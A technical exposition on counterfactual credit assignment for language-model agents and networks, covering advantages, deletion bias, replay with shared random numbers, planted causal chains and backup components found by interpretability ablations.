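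Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, objected that a good default is often hard to find, and that each agent's difference reward needs its own simulation. Their method, COMA, uses an average over the policy's own actions instead. It trains a critic, which is a model that predicts the average return Q for any combination of actions. An agent's action u then gets

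credit(u) = Q(u) − Σ π(u′) Q(u′)

The sum runs over every action u′ the agent could have taken, including u, and π(u′) is the probability the agent's policy assigns to u′. The other agents' actions stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, this kind of difference is called an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average at that point.

COMA's formula has the same form as the aristocrat utility. Earlier researchers had mostly kept to fixed defaults because of a circularity: the policy determines the average, and the average determines the payoff from which the policy learns. Foerster and colleagues avoid this problem by using a policy-gradient method, which changes the model's parameters so that actions with positive credit become more probable and actions with negative credit less so. The average update at a decision point is

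Σ π(a) × credit(a) × ∇log π(a)

where ∇log π(a) is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of action a. Since π(a) × ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a), subtracting the same number b from every action's credit changes the sum by −b × ∇Σπ(a). The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradient is zero and the subtraction has no effect on average. This is why, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the subtracted value (the baseline) can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's action. A good baseline reduces noise, and a bad one only makes learning slower.

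The agents in a team like COMA's act simultaneously, so none of them could have reacted to a change in another's action, and holding their actions fixed is harmless. In a single agent's run, later steps respond to earlier ones, so a test that changes one step must use either the recorded continuation or a fresh one. In the calculations below, Q(a) is the average reward after step a with a fresh continuation.

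### Five values for one reading

In Run 2, where the agent read only source A before answering, Q is 0.9 for reading A and also for reading B. An uninformative step is worth less, because one time in five the agent then answers without a source:

Q(uninformative step) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Weighting the three options by the policy's probabilities gives an average value of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.868

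Without reading A, the other two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.836. These figures give five different effects for the same reading of A:

| What replaces the reading of A | Effect of reading A | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, and the agent must answer at once | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | How much does the answer depend on having a source? |
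| An uninformative step, then a fresh continuation | 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16 | How much does a wasted step cost an agent that can still recover? |
| A sample from the policy, excluding A | 0.9 − 0.836 = 0.064 | How much better was A than what the agent would otherwise have done? |
| A sample from the policy, including A | 0.9 − 0.868 = 0.032 | How much better was A than the agent's average choice here? |
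| A reading of B | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | Did it matter which source the agent read? |

Each of the five figures is correct for the question it answers. The figure of 0.8 is large because the experimenter gives the agent no chance to recover, and the policy would never answer immediately on its own.

The figure of 0.032 is small mainly because the agent was very likely to read a source anyway. An advantage compares a step with what the agent usually does, so a step that the agent always takes has an advantage of exactly zero, even if every run would fail without it. That is reasonable for training, since the agent has nothing left to learn about whether to take the step. But a small advantage is not evidence that we could safely cut the step.

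Small effects also take more runs to measure. Suppose each comparison pairs one run that uses the reading with one that uses the replacement, and each run gives a reward of 0 or 1. Reducing the standard error to half the effect then takes about 800 pairs for an effect of 0.032, about 44 for 0.16, and one or two for 0.8.

### How a deletion changes what later steps see

Language-model agents often work in teams, where one might write a plan and another carry it out. To find out what a member contributed, some methods blank out its message and let the rest of the team finish. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that this estimates something different from the advantage of the message. Their argument carries over to the steps of a single agent, because the agent also reads what its earlier steps produced.

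Take a decision point where an agent writes a message, and a later decision point j. Let P₁ be the distribution of what j reads when the policy writes the message as usual, and P₀ the distribution when a blank replaces it. Let V be the average reward as a function of what j reads. Proposition 1 rests on two assumptions:

- The policy itself would write the blank message with probability less than 1.
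- The system builds later contexts by inserting earlier messages word for word, so anyone who sees a context containing the message can read the message off it.

Chen and colleagues measure the shift from P₁ to P₀ by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

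The proposition first gives a lower bound on this shift. Let S be the set of messages after which j can only read things that it could never read after a blank. The shift is at least π(S), the probability that the policy writes a message from S. The proof uses the event that j reads something it could never read after a blank. This event has probability 0 under deletion and at least π(S) under the ordinary policy, because every message in S leads to it. The distance between the two distributions is at least the difference between these probabilities. When j reads the message word for word, every message except the blank is in S, so the shift is at least 1 − π(blank), which equals the maximum of 1 if the policy never writes blanks.

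The second part limits how much the shift can matter to the reward. Chen and colleagues define the ablation bias B as the average of V under P₁ minus its average under P₀, and prove that

|B| ≤ (highest V − lowest V) × shift

Moving probability from some contexts to others can change the average by at most the amount moved times the gap between the best and worst contexts. Neither the change nor this bound depends on the number of runs, so more runs give a more precise estimate of each average but don't shrink the difference between the averages.

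We can calculate this for Run 2 when the agent must answer immediately after the deletion. The policy never produces an empty step, so the shift is 1. At the point of answering, V is either 0.9 or 0.1, so the bias can be at most 0.8. The actual bias, 0.868 − 0.1 = 0.768, is close to this limit.

But a maximal shift can also come with no bias. Suppose that deleting the reading leaves no trace and the agent simply gets its turn again. The next step's context now lacks a message, so the shift is still 1. Yet the agent faces its original choice with its original probabilities, so its average is still 0.868. Deletion here amounts to resampling the step from the policy, and the effect of reading A is 0.032. Two experimenters could therefore both report that they deleted the step and let the agent carry on, though one got 0.8 and the other 0.032.

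The proposition shows that deletions can give badly wrong values and that extra sampling won't fix the problem, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Chen and colleagues point out that the shift and the bias don't always occur together. When they measured the bias in a three-agent maths workflow, it averaged only 0.02 at the decision points where they expected it to matter most, although individual points varied much more.

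### One offset for every alternative

Chen and colleagues also concede that the bias is the same for every alternative at a given decision point. It measures what the agent's presence is worth there, whichever message it happens to write. Deletion therefore leaves the order of the alternatives intact and moves all their credits by one offset. The same is true of any other reference that ignores which step the agent took. For the three options in Run 2:

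| Reference | Read A | Read B | Uninformative step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the step and answer at once | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Take an uninformative step | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Read B | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Sample from the whole policy | 0.032 | 0.032 | −0.128 |

In every row, reading a source scores 0.16 higher than the uninformative step. Each value in the deletion row is 0.768 higher than the corresponding value in the bottom row, and this difference is the bias calculated above.

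Comparisons between decision points are less safe because each point has its own offset. Suppose the agent later chooses an answer format that is 0.1 better than its average choice at that point, and that deleting the formatting step makes no difference on average, so the offset is zero. The good formatting choice then has a deletion effect of 0.1, while the uninformative step has one of 0.64. Ranking the steps of a run by their deletion effects would therefore put a below-average step far above a good one.

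The offset depends only on what happened before the step, so it cancels out of the average policy-gradient update, for the same reason that COMA's baseline does. All four rows of the table therefore produce the same average update. Deletion gives a biased estimate of the advantage but an unbiased estimate of the gradient, so calling it "biased" is slightly misleading when the only goal is to train the agent.

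The cancellation holds only on average. When the agent takes the uninformative step, a credit of 0.64 reinforces that step, and it takes many samples of the better steps to outweigh this. If a method uses the credits for something else, such as keeping only the highest-scoring steps of each run, there may be no cancellation.

None of this solves the puzzle of Run 1, in which the agent read both sources. Chen and colleagues call an agent redundant if its message never reaches any later reader. Neither reading in Run 1 is redundant in that sense, because the agent sees both. Deleting either one changes the agent's context as much as a deletion can, but the chance of a right answer stays at 0.9.

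Exact advantages don't measure what the two readings are worth together either. If the agent in Run 1 has the same options at its first step as in Run 2, reading A has an advantage of 0.032, and reading B afterwards has an advantage of 0 because the agent already has what it needs. These add up to 0.032, but having read at least one source is worth 0.8. The gap comes from how advantage is defined, so even a perfect estimate would not remove it.

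### Excluding the step the agent took

A replacement sampled from the policy may repeat the original step. In Run 2, half the samples would be another reading of A. Comparing A with itself doesn't measure its value relative to anything else, so an experimenter might want to reject repeats and draw again.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, do this for software-engineering agents. Their method returns to a chosen step, samples a different action, lets the policy finish the task, and subtracts the new outcome from the original one. They prove that if the environment is deterministic and can return exactly to the earlier state, and if the position of the tested step is fixed in advance, the difference has the average value

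Q(a) − average Q of the alternatives, never including a

They note that only an idealised version, which samples from the ordinary policy and allows repeats, recovers the classical advantage. The two quantities are easy to convert. Write M for the average value of the other options. The policy's overall average is then V = π(a) Q(a) + (1 − π(a)) M, and so

Q(a) − V = (1 − π(a)) × (Q(a) − M)

The advantage of reading A in Run 2 is 0.032 = 0.5 × 0.064. If the agent read A 99% of the time and kept its other options in the same proportions, the contrast that excludes A would still be 0.064, but the advantage would drop to 0.00064.

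Excluding repeats reduces the number of runs needed. Bringing the standard error down to half the effect takes about 220 pairs of runs with repeats excluded, where the effect is 0.064, compared with 800 with repeats included, where it is 0.032. If the experimenter knows π(a), multiplying the estimate that excludes repeats by 1 − π(a) gives the advantage with the same relative precision.

In practice, Li and colleagues also sample at a temperature of 0.7. A temperature of 1 would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values make its likelier choices more dominant. If each option in Run 2 were a single token, this would raise B's share among the alternatives from 60% to about 64% and reduce the contrast from 0.064 to 0.057. The sampling temperature is therefore part of the definition of the credit.

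The result also depends on what counts as "the same step". A language model can ask for source A in many wordings, each with a tiny probability. If the experimenter rejects only exact repeats, most requests for A remain among the alternatives, and the result moves back towards 0.032. Rejecting exact repeats works better for structured tool calls, where two requests for the same file are more likely to be identical.

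Chen and colleagues use a method that sounds similar but gives a different result. They sample several messages at a decision point and compare each one with the average of the others. Each message's baseline leaves out that message but may include another sample that repeats it. Their Proposition 2 shows that this comparison equals the ordinary advantage on average, provided that the samples are independent, their number doesn't depend on the results, and the recorded text contains everything needed to restart the run faithfully. In Run 2, the other samples, including repeats of A, would have an average value of 0.868.

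### References that respond to the step

A reference that excludes the step taken depends on that step, so the cancellation argument no longer covers it. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, explain what goes wrong in general. They define the credit of action a after history h as

Δ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − B(h)

Here B(h) is the average score of alternatives drawn from a chosen distribution (not the ablation bias, which is also written B). A frozen copy of the policy finishes the run in both cases. The distribution can depend on anything in the history, but not on the agent's chosen action or anything that followed it.

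Their Theorem 2 states that under this condition, the average of the credits times ∇log π(a), summed over the run, equals the gradient of the agent's expected score. Any distribution that depends only on the history will do. If the reference is instead B(h, a), which varies with the action, the average update gains the extra term

−E[Σ ∇log π(a) × B(h, a)]

which need not be zero.

The proof includes a small counterexample. An agent chooses between action 1, which scores 1, and action 0, which scores 0. It picks action 1 with probability p, which a single parameter (the log-odds) controls. The derivative of the expected score with respect to that parameter is p(1 − p), so training should make action 1 more likely. If the reference always has the same value as the action taken, action 1 gets 1 − 1 = 0 and action 0 gets 0 − 0 = 0. Both comparisons are accurate, but the agent can't learn from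 them which action is better.

This could easily happen with a helper model that sees the agent's step and suggests something comparable. In Run 2, it might suggest B when the agent reads A, A when the agent reads B, and another uninformative step when the agent takes an uninformative one. Every credit is then zero, even though reading either source is better than reading neither. Always using B as the reference is safe. It also gives A a credit of zero, but it gives the uninformative step −0.16, which the agent learns from.

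The update can even favour the worse action. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another never does. A helper that tries to improve on the agent's choice finds a version of the first action that always succeeds, but can't make the second succeed. Subtracting the helper's success rate from the agent's gives the better action 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the worse one 0 − 0 = 0, so training favours the action that never works. Bonagiri and colleagues' corrected steps also depend on the agent's choice, since a model writes them in response to the agent's failed step. They can be used to test whether a correction would have saved the run, but subtracting the correction's value from the original step's wouldn't be a safe training signal.

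Excluding the step taken is a much milder case. In the two-action example, action 1 is always compared with action 0 and the other way round, giving credits of 1 and −1. The average update is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the true derivative but in the right direction. With more than two options, the distortion is uneven. In Run 2, excluding the step taken gives these credits:

- **Reading A:** 0.9 − 0.836 = 0.064
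- **Reading B:** 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.74)/0.7 ≈ 0.046
- **Uninformative step:** 0.74 − 0.9 = −0.16

A and B are equally good, but A gets more credit because the agent already reads it more often, so taking A out of the alternatives leaves a larger share of uninformative steps than taking B out. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each option, the average push on A's score rises from 0.016 to 0.025, while the push on B's stays at 0.0096. This does no harm here, since either source will do, but it needlessly strengthens the agent's habit of reading A. Multiplying each credit by 1 − π(a) would remove the distortion. Li and colleagues don't claim that their full method follows the ordinary gradient. They choose which steps to test after seeing the whole run, and say that this gives some steps more weight than others.

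Theorem 2 holds only on average, for the policy that collected the runs, and Meng and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee any particular update will improve the agent. The credits also depend on how the frozen policy continues, so they go out of date as the agent learns. Suppose at most L steps remain after the tested one, and the new policy's choice at each differs from the old one's by at most ε in total variation. Meng and colleagues prove that a credit can change by at most 2Lε, or 2 if that is smaller. With 20 steps left and ε = 0.01, a credit could change by up to 0.4.

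If the agent in Run 2 learned to recover from every uninformative step, the effect of reading A instead of taking such a step would fall from 0.16 to zero, even though reading A would be as useful as before.

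## Simulations in which the true causes are known

The Run 2 example specifies every probability, so we can calculate the true effect of each step and check any measurement against it. We don't know the true effects for a deployed agent. If a test attributes a failure to step 7, the usual check is another test, which may have the same flaw. Researchers therefore build small artificial agents, decide in advance which steps will affect the outcome, and see whether a credit test finds those steps.

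Simulations can catch errors that ordinary checks miss. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of firefighting agents in a simulator that can return to any moment of a fire and try a different action. Four COMA-style critics explained 91% to 95% of the variance in the team's return. But when Moghaddasi replayed each possible action to the end of the fire, the critics' errors in credit were 9 to 16 times as large as the errors from giving every action a credit of zero. The replays were also noisy, and for one critic even 256 replays per action did not settle how the actions ranked. Planting the causes avoids this noise, because the designer knows the right answer exactly.

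### The last step that could still rescue the run

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, can resample a step, force an action, change an observation, edit the history or switch the model. To assign blame, it resamples one step many times and generates a fresh continuation each time. The step's effect is the difference between the rate of bad outcomes in these runs and the outcome of the original run, with a confidence interval.

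Resampling an early step can give it too much credit, because the agent also redoes every later step. Suppose a support agent greets a customer, decides whether to grant a refund, and writes a confirmation. The greeting has no influence on the decision, and the agent wrongly grants the refund half the time. If we resample the greeting in a run that went wrong, the agent decides about the refund again and gets it right half the time, so the greeting appears to matter exactly as much as the decision.

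Shah's point-of-commitment rule assigns the failure to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, resampling no longer rescues the run. In the refund example, resampling the confirmation doesn't change the outcome, so the rule correctly selects the decision.

The tool comes with a similar check, a three-step model in which the middle step determines the outcome. The rule picked the middle step, and resampling the last step had no significant effect. This is an easy case, because nothing after the decisive step affects the outcome. In a real run, a later step often carries out an earlier decision, and may do so imperfectly.

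### An inert step with the same score as a decisive one

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, plants a harder structure. Each of four steps takes the value 0 or 1, and the outcome y depends on two of them:

- a₀ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and affects nothing.
- a₁, a retrieval, is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- a₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and affects nothing.
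- a₃, a tool call, equals a₁ if u₃ < q, and 1 − a₁ otherwise.
- y = w × a₁ + (1 − w) × a₃

Here u₃ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the tool call copies the retrieval with probability q and reverses it otherwise. The weight w is the part of the outcome that depends directly on the retrieval. Mahale sets q = 0.9 and w = 0.5, and starts from a run in which the four steps were 0, 1, 1 and 1. In that run, the tool call copied the retrieval and the outcome was 1.

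A *total effect* lets the later steps respond to the change, and a *direct effect* does not. Mahale resamples a step and measures two total effects, one with fresh random numbers for the later steps and one with the original random numbers. For the direct effect, all later steps repeat their original actions. The indirect effect is what remains when the direct effect is subtracted from the total effect with the original numbers. All the effects are the average outcome after the change minus the original outcome, so a negative value means that redoing the step tends to make the outcome worse. (This is the reverse of the order used for Run 1 and Run 2.)

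| Step | Total effect, fresh numbers | Total effect, original numbers | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₀ (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| a₂ (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh numbers, the inert a₀ scores the same as the retrieval. Resampling a₀ makes the agent draw the retrieval and the tool call again. Each is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Resampling the retrieval gives the same average. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold can separate them. The inert a₂ matches the tool call in the same way. Whether a₂ or the tool call is resampled, the retrieval stays at 1 and the tool call copies it nine times in ten, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5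 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.05.

The choice of reference is as much to blame for this as the fresh numbers are. The original outcome of 1 was partly good luck, and each score compares that one lucky result with an average. Comparing a logged success with an average caused the same error in Run 1. Suppose we instead compare two averages, as Haiyue Zhang does, by keeping the original step in one set of runs and resampling it in the other, with fresh continuations in both:

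- **a₀:** 0.5 − 0.5 = 0
- **Retrieval:** 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45
- **a₂:** 0.95 − 0.95 = 0
- **Tool call:** 0.95 − 1 = −0.05

This separates the inert steps from the others without reusing any random numbers. Mahale excludes the comparison by defining every effect as a contrast with the run that actually happened. That definition suits Mahale's purpose of investigating a particular decision, but training doesn't require it. Even the misleading scores for a₀ average to zero over many runs, because the lucky and unlucky runs balance.

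### Reusing the original luck

Simulation researchers call the reuse of the original random numbers *common random numbers*. In Mahale's chain, resampling a₀ this way leaves the draws behind a₁ and a₃ unchanged. Nothing that affects the outcome changes, so the effect is exactly zero. Resampling the retrieval still gives −0.50, because the tool call copies the new retrieval. Half of the new retrievals repeat the original and leave the outcome at 1, while the other half lower it to 0.

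Moghaddasi shows how much noise reusing random numbers can remove. In the wildfire simulator, an agent's credit for treating part of the map is the burning that the treatment prevents in the next step. That credit can't be negative, since a treatment never increases burning there. When the simulations with and without the treatment used the same random numbers for the fire, no measured credit was negative. With independent numbers, 46.9% of measured credits were negative and the variance was 934 times as large, although the expected credit was the same. Reusing the numbers doesn't solve the redundancy problem. Two agents that treat the same cells in the same way still both get zero credit, like the two readings in Run 1.

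Reusing random numbers is harder with a language model, because a different step may be longer than the original and shift everything after it. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) solves this for agents that search a fixed collection of documents. The paper treats sampling as a fixed rule that turns the model's probabilities and some random numbers (known as Gumbel noise) into a token. Each set of random numbers is labelled by turn, line and position in the line, so if the agent writes a longer query on turn 2, turn 3 still starts with its original numbers. With a single random seed for the whole run instead, the correlation between the paired outcomes fell from 0.57 to 0.29.

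Surio and colleagues compared their credits for 1,036 decisions with advantages they estimated from 128 runs per decision. Where the advantage was at least 0.05 in either direction, their credit had the wrong sign 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for Li and colleagues' replay method, which uses independent randomness. Surio and colleagues also prove that their credit equals the ordinary advantage on average however far the two runs diverge, so poor alignment reduces precision but doesn't introduce bias.

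This method requires the experimenter to control the random numbers from the start. If nobody saved them, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer random numbers that could have produced the text and then generate an alternative text from the same numbers.

### How a decisive step can score exactly zero

Now take a run of Mahale's chain with u₃ = 0.95, so that the tool call reverses the retrieval. The retrieval was 1, the tool call was 0, and the outcome was 0.5. Keep u₃ and replace the retrieval with a new value a₁′. The tool call becomes 1 − a₁′, and the outcome is

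y = w × a₁′ + (1 − w) × (1 − a₁′) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) × a₁′

At w = 0.5, the last term is zero and y is 0.5 whatever the new retrieval is. The original outcome was also 0.5, so the effect is zero. Raising the retrieval from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 directly and subtracts 0.5 through the tool call.

This happens whenever u₃ is at least q, which has probability 1 − q, or one run in ten. Mahale counted it in 9.74% of 20,000 simulated runs. Repeating the test on such a run would give zero every time. Using fresh random numbers doesn't reveal the retrieval's role either, because the average outcome of 0.5 happens to equal the original outcome. Comparing two averages does reveal it, with the same −0.45 as before, but that figure describes what a retrieval of 1 usually does, and in this run the tool call did the opposite.

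The exact zero needs equal weights, and when Mahale tried weights from 0.2 to 0.8, it appeared only at 0.5. Nearly equal weights can still make the effect misleadingly small. At w = 0.6, the retrieval's total effect is −0.5 on a run where the tool call copied a retrieval of 1, but only −0.1 on a run where the tool call reversed it.

The zero, like the verdict on Run 2's right answer, depends on how the random number affects the outcome. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) have to assume a condition on the noise to get a single answer.

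In Mahale's chain, u₃ decides whether the tool call copies or reverses the retrieval. The probabilities would be the same if the tool call instead returned 1 whenever u₃ was below its probability of returning 1, which is 0.9 after a retrieval of 1 and 0.1 after a retrieval of 0. At u₃ = 0.95, the tool call would then return 0 whatever the retrieval was. Changing the retrieval to 0 would lower the outcome from 0.5 to 0, so the average effect of resampling would be −0.25. Under this rule, the retrieval never scores zero. Gumbel noise works the same way for a choice between two options, so the figure of one run in ten comes from the copy-or-reverse rule, not from the policy's probabilities.

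But cancellation doesn't require that rule. In Mahale's example, a retrieval supports approving an application but also leads a later verification step to raise a flag. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, uses an older medical case. Researchers suspect that a birth-control pill causes blood clots, but the pill also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely. If the two effects were equally strong, the pill would make no difference to the overall rate of clots, even though it caused some of them.

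### Pinning the later steps

The retrieval has a nonzero direct effect in the run where its total effect was zero. If the tool call is held at its original 0, the outcome is 0.5 × a₁′, which averages 0.25. The original outcome was 0.5, so the direct effect is −0.25. Mahale measured an average magnitude of 0.254 across 18 such runs.

Holding all later steps fixed in this way is the same as using a recorded continuation. If the direct effect isn't zero, the later actions, held at their actual values, are a witness in Halpern's sense. In this run, "the tool call returned 0" is the witness that makes the retrieval a cause of the 0.5 outcome, even though the retrieval fails the but-for test.

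A direct effect of zero proves much less. If w were 0, the retrieval would influence the outcome only through the tool call, so pinning the tool call would hide that influence completely, even though the total effect with the original random numbers would be 0.5 in size on every run.

Pearl adds that the result depends on the values we hold the later variables at. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when treated, and the treatment might work only with aspirin. If we hold the aspirin at the amount the patient takes without treatment, which is none, the treatment has no direct effect. If we prescribe aspirin in both cases, the treatment has a direct effect. Pearl calls the first a natural direct effect and the second a controlled one. Pinning an agent's later steps to their original actions gives the natural effect, so a test that pins them to some other sequence would measure a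 different effect.

Pinning can make the edited run off-distribution. In the original run from the table, the retrieval and the tool call were both 1. If resampling changes the retrieval to 0 while the tool call stays pinned at 1, the policy would have produced that tool call with probability 0.1. Mahale's simulation gave 0.097. If resampling leaves the retrieval at 1, the simulated probability is 0.899, but this case provides no information because the run is unchanged. Mahale first reported the average over both cases but later dropped it because it is one half for every value of q.

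A more reliable agent makes the problem worse. At q = 0.99, the tool call almost always copies the retrieval, and a pinned run with a changed retrieval is plausible only 1% of the time. Mahale concludes that the indirect effect is then at best a bound.

But in this chain, pinning is much less artificial on the runs where the total effect is zero, which are the runs that most need it. In those runs, the tool call had unusually reversed the retrieval. Changing the retrieval to 0 and keeping the tool call at 0 therefore gives a combination that the policy produces nine times in ten. Pinning is likely to be more artificial on long runs. If each of 20 later steps remained 80% likely after the change, the whole pinned sequence would have a probability of about 1%.

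### Steps that the policy always takes

Resampling can also give a zero because the replacement never differs from the original. With q = 1, the tool call in Mahale's chain always copies the retrieval, so resampling it gives the same tool call every time, and both total effects and the direct effect are zero. Yet forcing the tool call to 0 in the original run would lower the outcome from 1 to 0.5, though the policy would never do this by itself.

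Mahale therefore reports each effect with a change rate, the share of resamples that differed from the original step. The retrieval's change rate was 0.505, so about half of its resamples gave a different step to compare with the original. Because no resample changed the tool call, its change rate was 0, and its score of zero is not evidence that it had no influence.

Resampled steps match the original more often as an agent learns, because training makes its choices more predictable. In Surio and colleagues' experiments, the share of identical resamples rose from 5.2% to 29.4% over training. They assign these comparisons zero credit without running anything further, which is correct for estimating an advantage.

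### Which of two steps to blame

Mahale also ran Shah's point-of-commitment rule on the chain and compared it with a rule that picks the step with the largest total effect under the original random numbers. Over 60 runs, Shah's rule picked the tool call every time, while the largest-effect rule picked the retrieval 52 times and the tool call 8 times.

In the equations, when the tool call copies the retrieval, the retrieval's effect is 0.5 in size and the tool call's is 0.05, so the largest-effect rule picks the retrieval. When the tool call reverses the retrieval, the retrieval's effect is zero and the tool call's is 0.45, so both rules pick the tool call. The two rules agree only when the retrieval's effect has cancelled out, so their agreement is not evidence that either has found the right step.

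Both answers are defensible. The tool call is the last point where a different action could have changed the outcome, which makes it a possible place for a final check. The retrieval supplied the content that the tool call normally passes on, so someone who wants to correct the information would start there. Mahale doesn't score either rule as wrong, and argues that anyone who reports a responsible step should say which question they were answering.

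Shah's rule has a further weakness on this chain, because the step it blames in a given run depends on the number of re-runs. In the original run, the tool call's effect is only −0.05. With 20 re-runs, a 95% interval would extend about 0.07 on either side and so would usually include zero. The rule would then move back to the retrieval, or occasionally stop at the inert a₂, whose effect is also −0.05. With several hundred re-runs, it would reliably pick the tool call.

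### From planted chains to deployed agents

A method that fails on a four-step chain has a real flaw, but one that passes may only have avoided the problems its designer thought of. In an example from Mahale, one planned analysis ranked steps by their indirect effect divided by their total effect, as if this ratio were a share between 0 and 1. With w = 0.2 and the tool call's contribution subtracted instead of added, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.40, for a total of 0.30. Its "share" is therefore 133%, higher than the 100% of a step that works entirely through later steps. Mahale hadn't noticed the problem before because the direct and indirect effects had the same sign in every earlier test model.

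The chains also leave out most of what makes language models hard to test. They have two options per step, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. A simple way to reuse a random number is to line up the tokens in a fixed order, give each a stretch proportional to its probability, and pick the token where the number falls. Mahale compared pairs of probability distributions that differed by 0.18 in total variation. The best possible method picks the same token from both distributions 82% of the time. The simple method did so 63% of the time with 32 tokens, but only 0.4% with 100,000. Gumbel noise is much safer, since Surio and colleagues' bound guarantees about 69% for any number of tokens. But that figure is for one token, and small differences add up over a long answer.

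Exact replay can fail even when the experimenter fixes every random choice. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, gave 80 different answers because the server's varying load changed its calculations. Shah got exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time, but replays from hosted models varied, so Shah's tool reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. An effect smaller than this background variation can't be measured. Shah's demonstrations also use mock tools, so they don't address how to repeat a step that sends an email or spends money.

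No one yet knows how often a decisive step scores zero in a deployed agent. The 10% in Mahale's chain follows from the chosen values of q and w and the rule for u₃. Mahale has published a plan for comparing the steps that monitoring tools highlight with those that replay identifies as causes but, lacking access to a live system, has not carried it out.

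## Removing sentences of reasoning and parts of networks

Researchers have run many removal tests on language models' networks and on the reasoning that models write before answering, both of which are easier to take apart than a deployed agent. An experimenter can read and overwrite every intermediate value in a network, and can cut the written reasoning at any sentence and let the model continue. Backups, redundancy and unnatural replacements distorted the results in both settings.

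### Parts that take over from each other

Interpretability researchers often study how a network computes its output by overwriting one component and measuring how the output changes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that this method systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons each excite a third, and either is enough to bring it close to its maximum. Overwriting one of them changes almost nothing, so a search that tests one component at a time discards both. Finding them requires overwriting several components together, and there are far too many combinations to try.

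The best-documented cases involve preemption, where a backup takes over when the main cause is removed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small (released in 2019) completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Three of these, called "name mover" heads, copy the right name to the output. The researchers measured performance by the gap between the two names' logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities.

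When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap shrank by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the team labelled the eight most influential "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the other four copied both names equally or favoured John. The case therefore seems to involve both plain redundancy and preemption.

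Wang and colleagues found the name movers despite the backups because they changed only each head's direct route to the output and kept other heads from reacting. A recorded continuation likewise keeps an agent's later steps from reacting to a change in an earlier one.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, with later layers held fixed, and the total effect of removing the layer, with later layers free to respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer could also have damaged later layers and made the total effect larger. In their examples,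 removing one attention layer made a later one contribute much more.

At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributed 1 would then appear to contribute only 0.3. Not all of this came from backups, though. Some late layers normally push the top answer's logit down, and they pushed less when an attention layer had added less. McGrath and colleagues separate the two mechanisms with a small model, in which a component x normally equals the input u and the output is

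y = x + f(x, u)

- **Self-repair:** f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise. The output is u with or without x.
- **Erasure:** f = −x. The output is 0 with or without x.

Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both self-repair and erasure. Self-repair matches Run 2, where the agent would probably have read another source. Erasure resembles the cancellation in Mahale's chain, where the tool call reversed the retrieval. An experimenter who records only the outcome can't tell the two apart, but the difference is obvious from what the later parts did.

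Mueller treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that simple removals would identify the main component but miss its backup. That is true only because the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensated fully, removing the main component would not change the output, and simple removals would miss both.

Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated full simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to each other's effects, so each has a measurable effect. With a success-or-failure reward, however, a right answer earns 1 whether or not a second source makes the agent more confident. Removing one of two redundant sources can therefore change a logit slightly without changing the reward.

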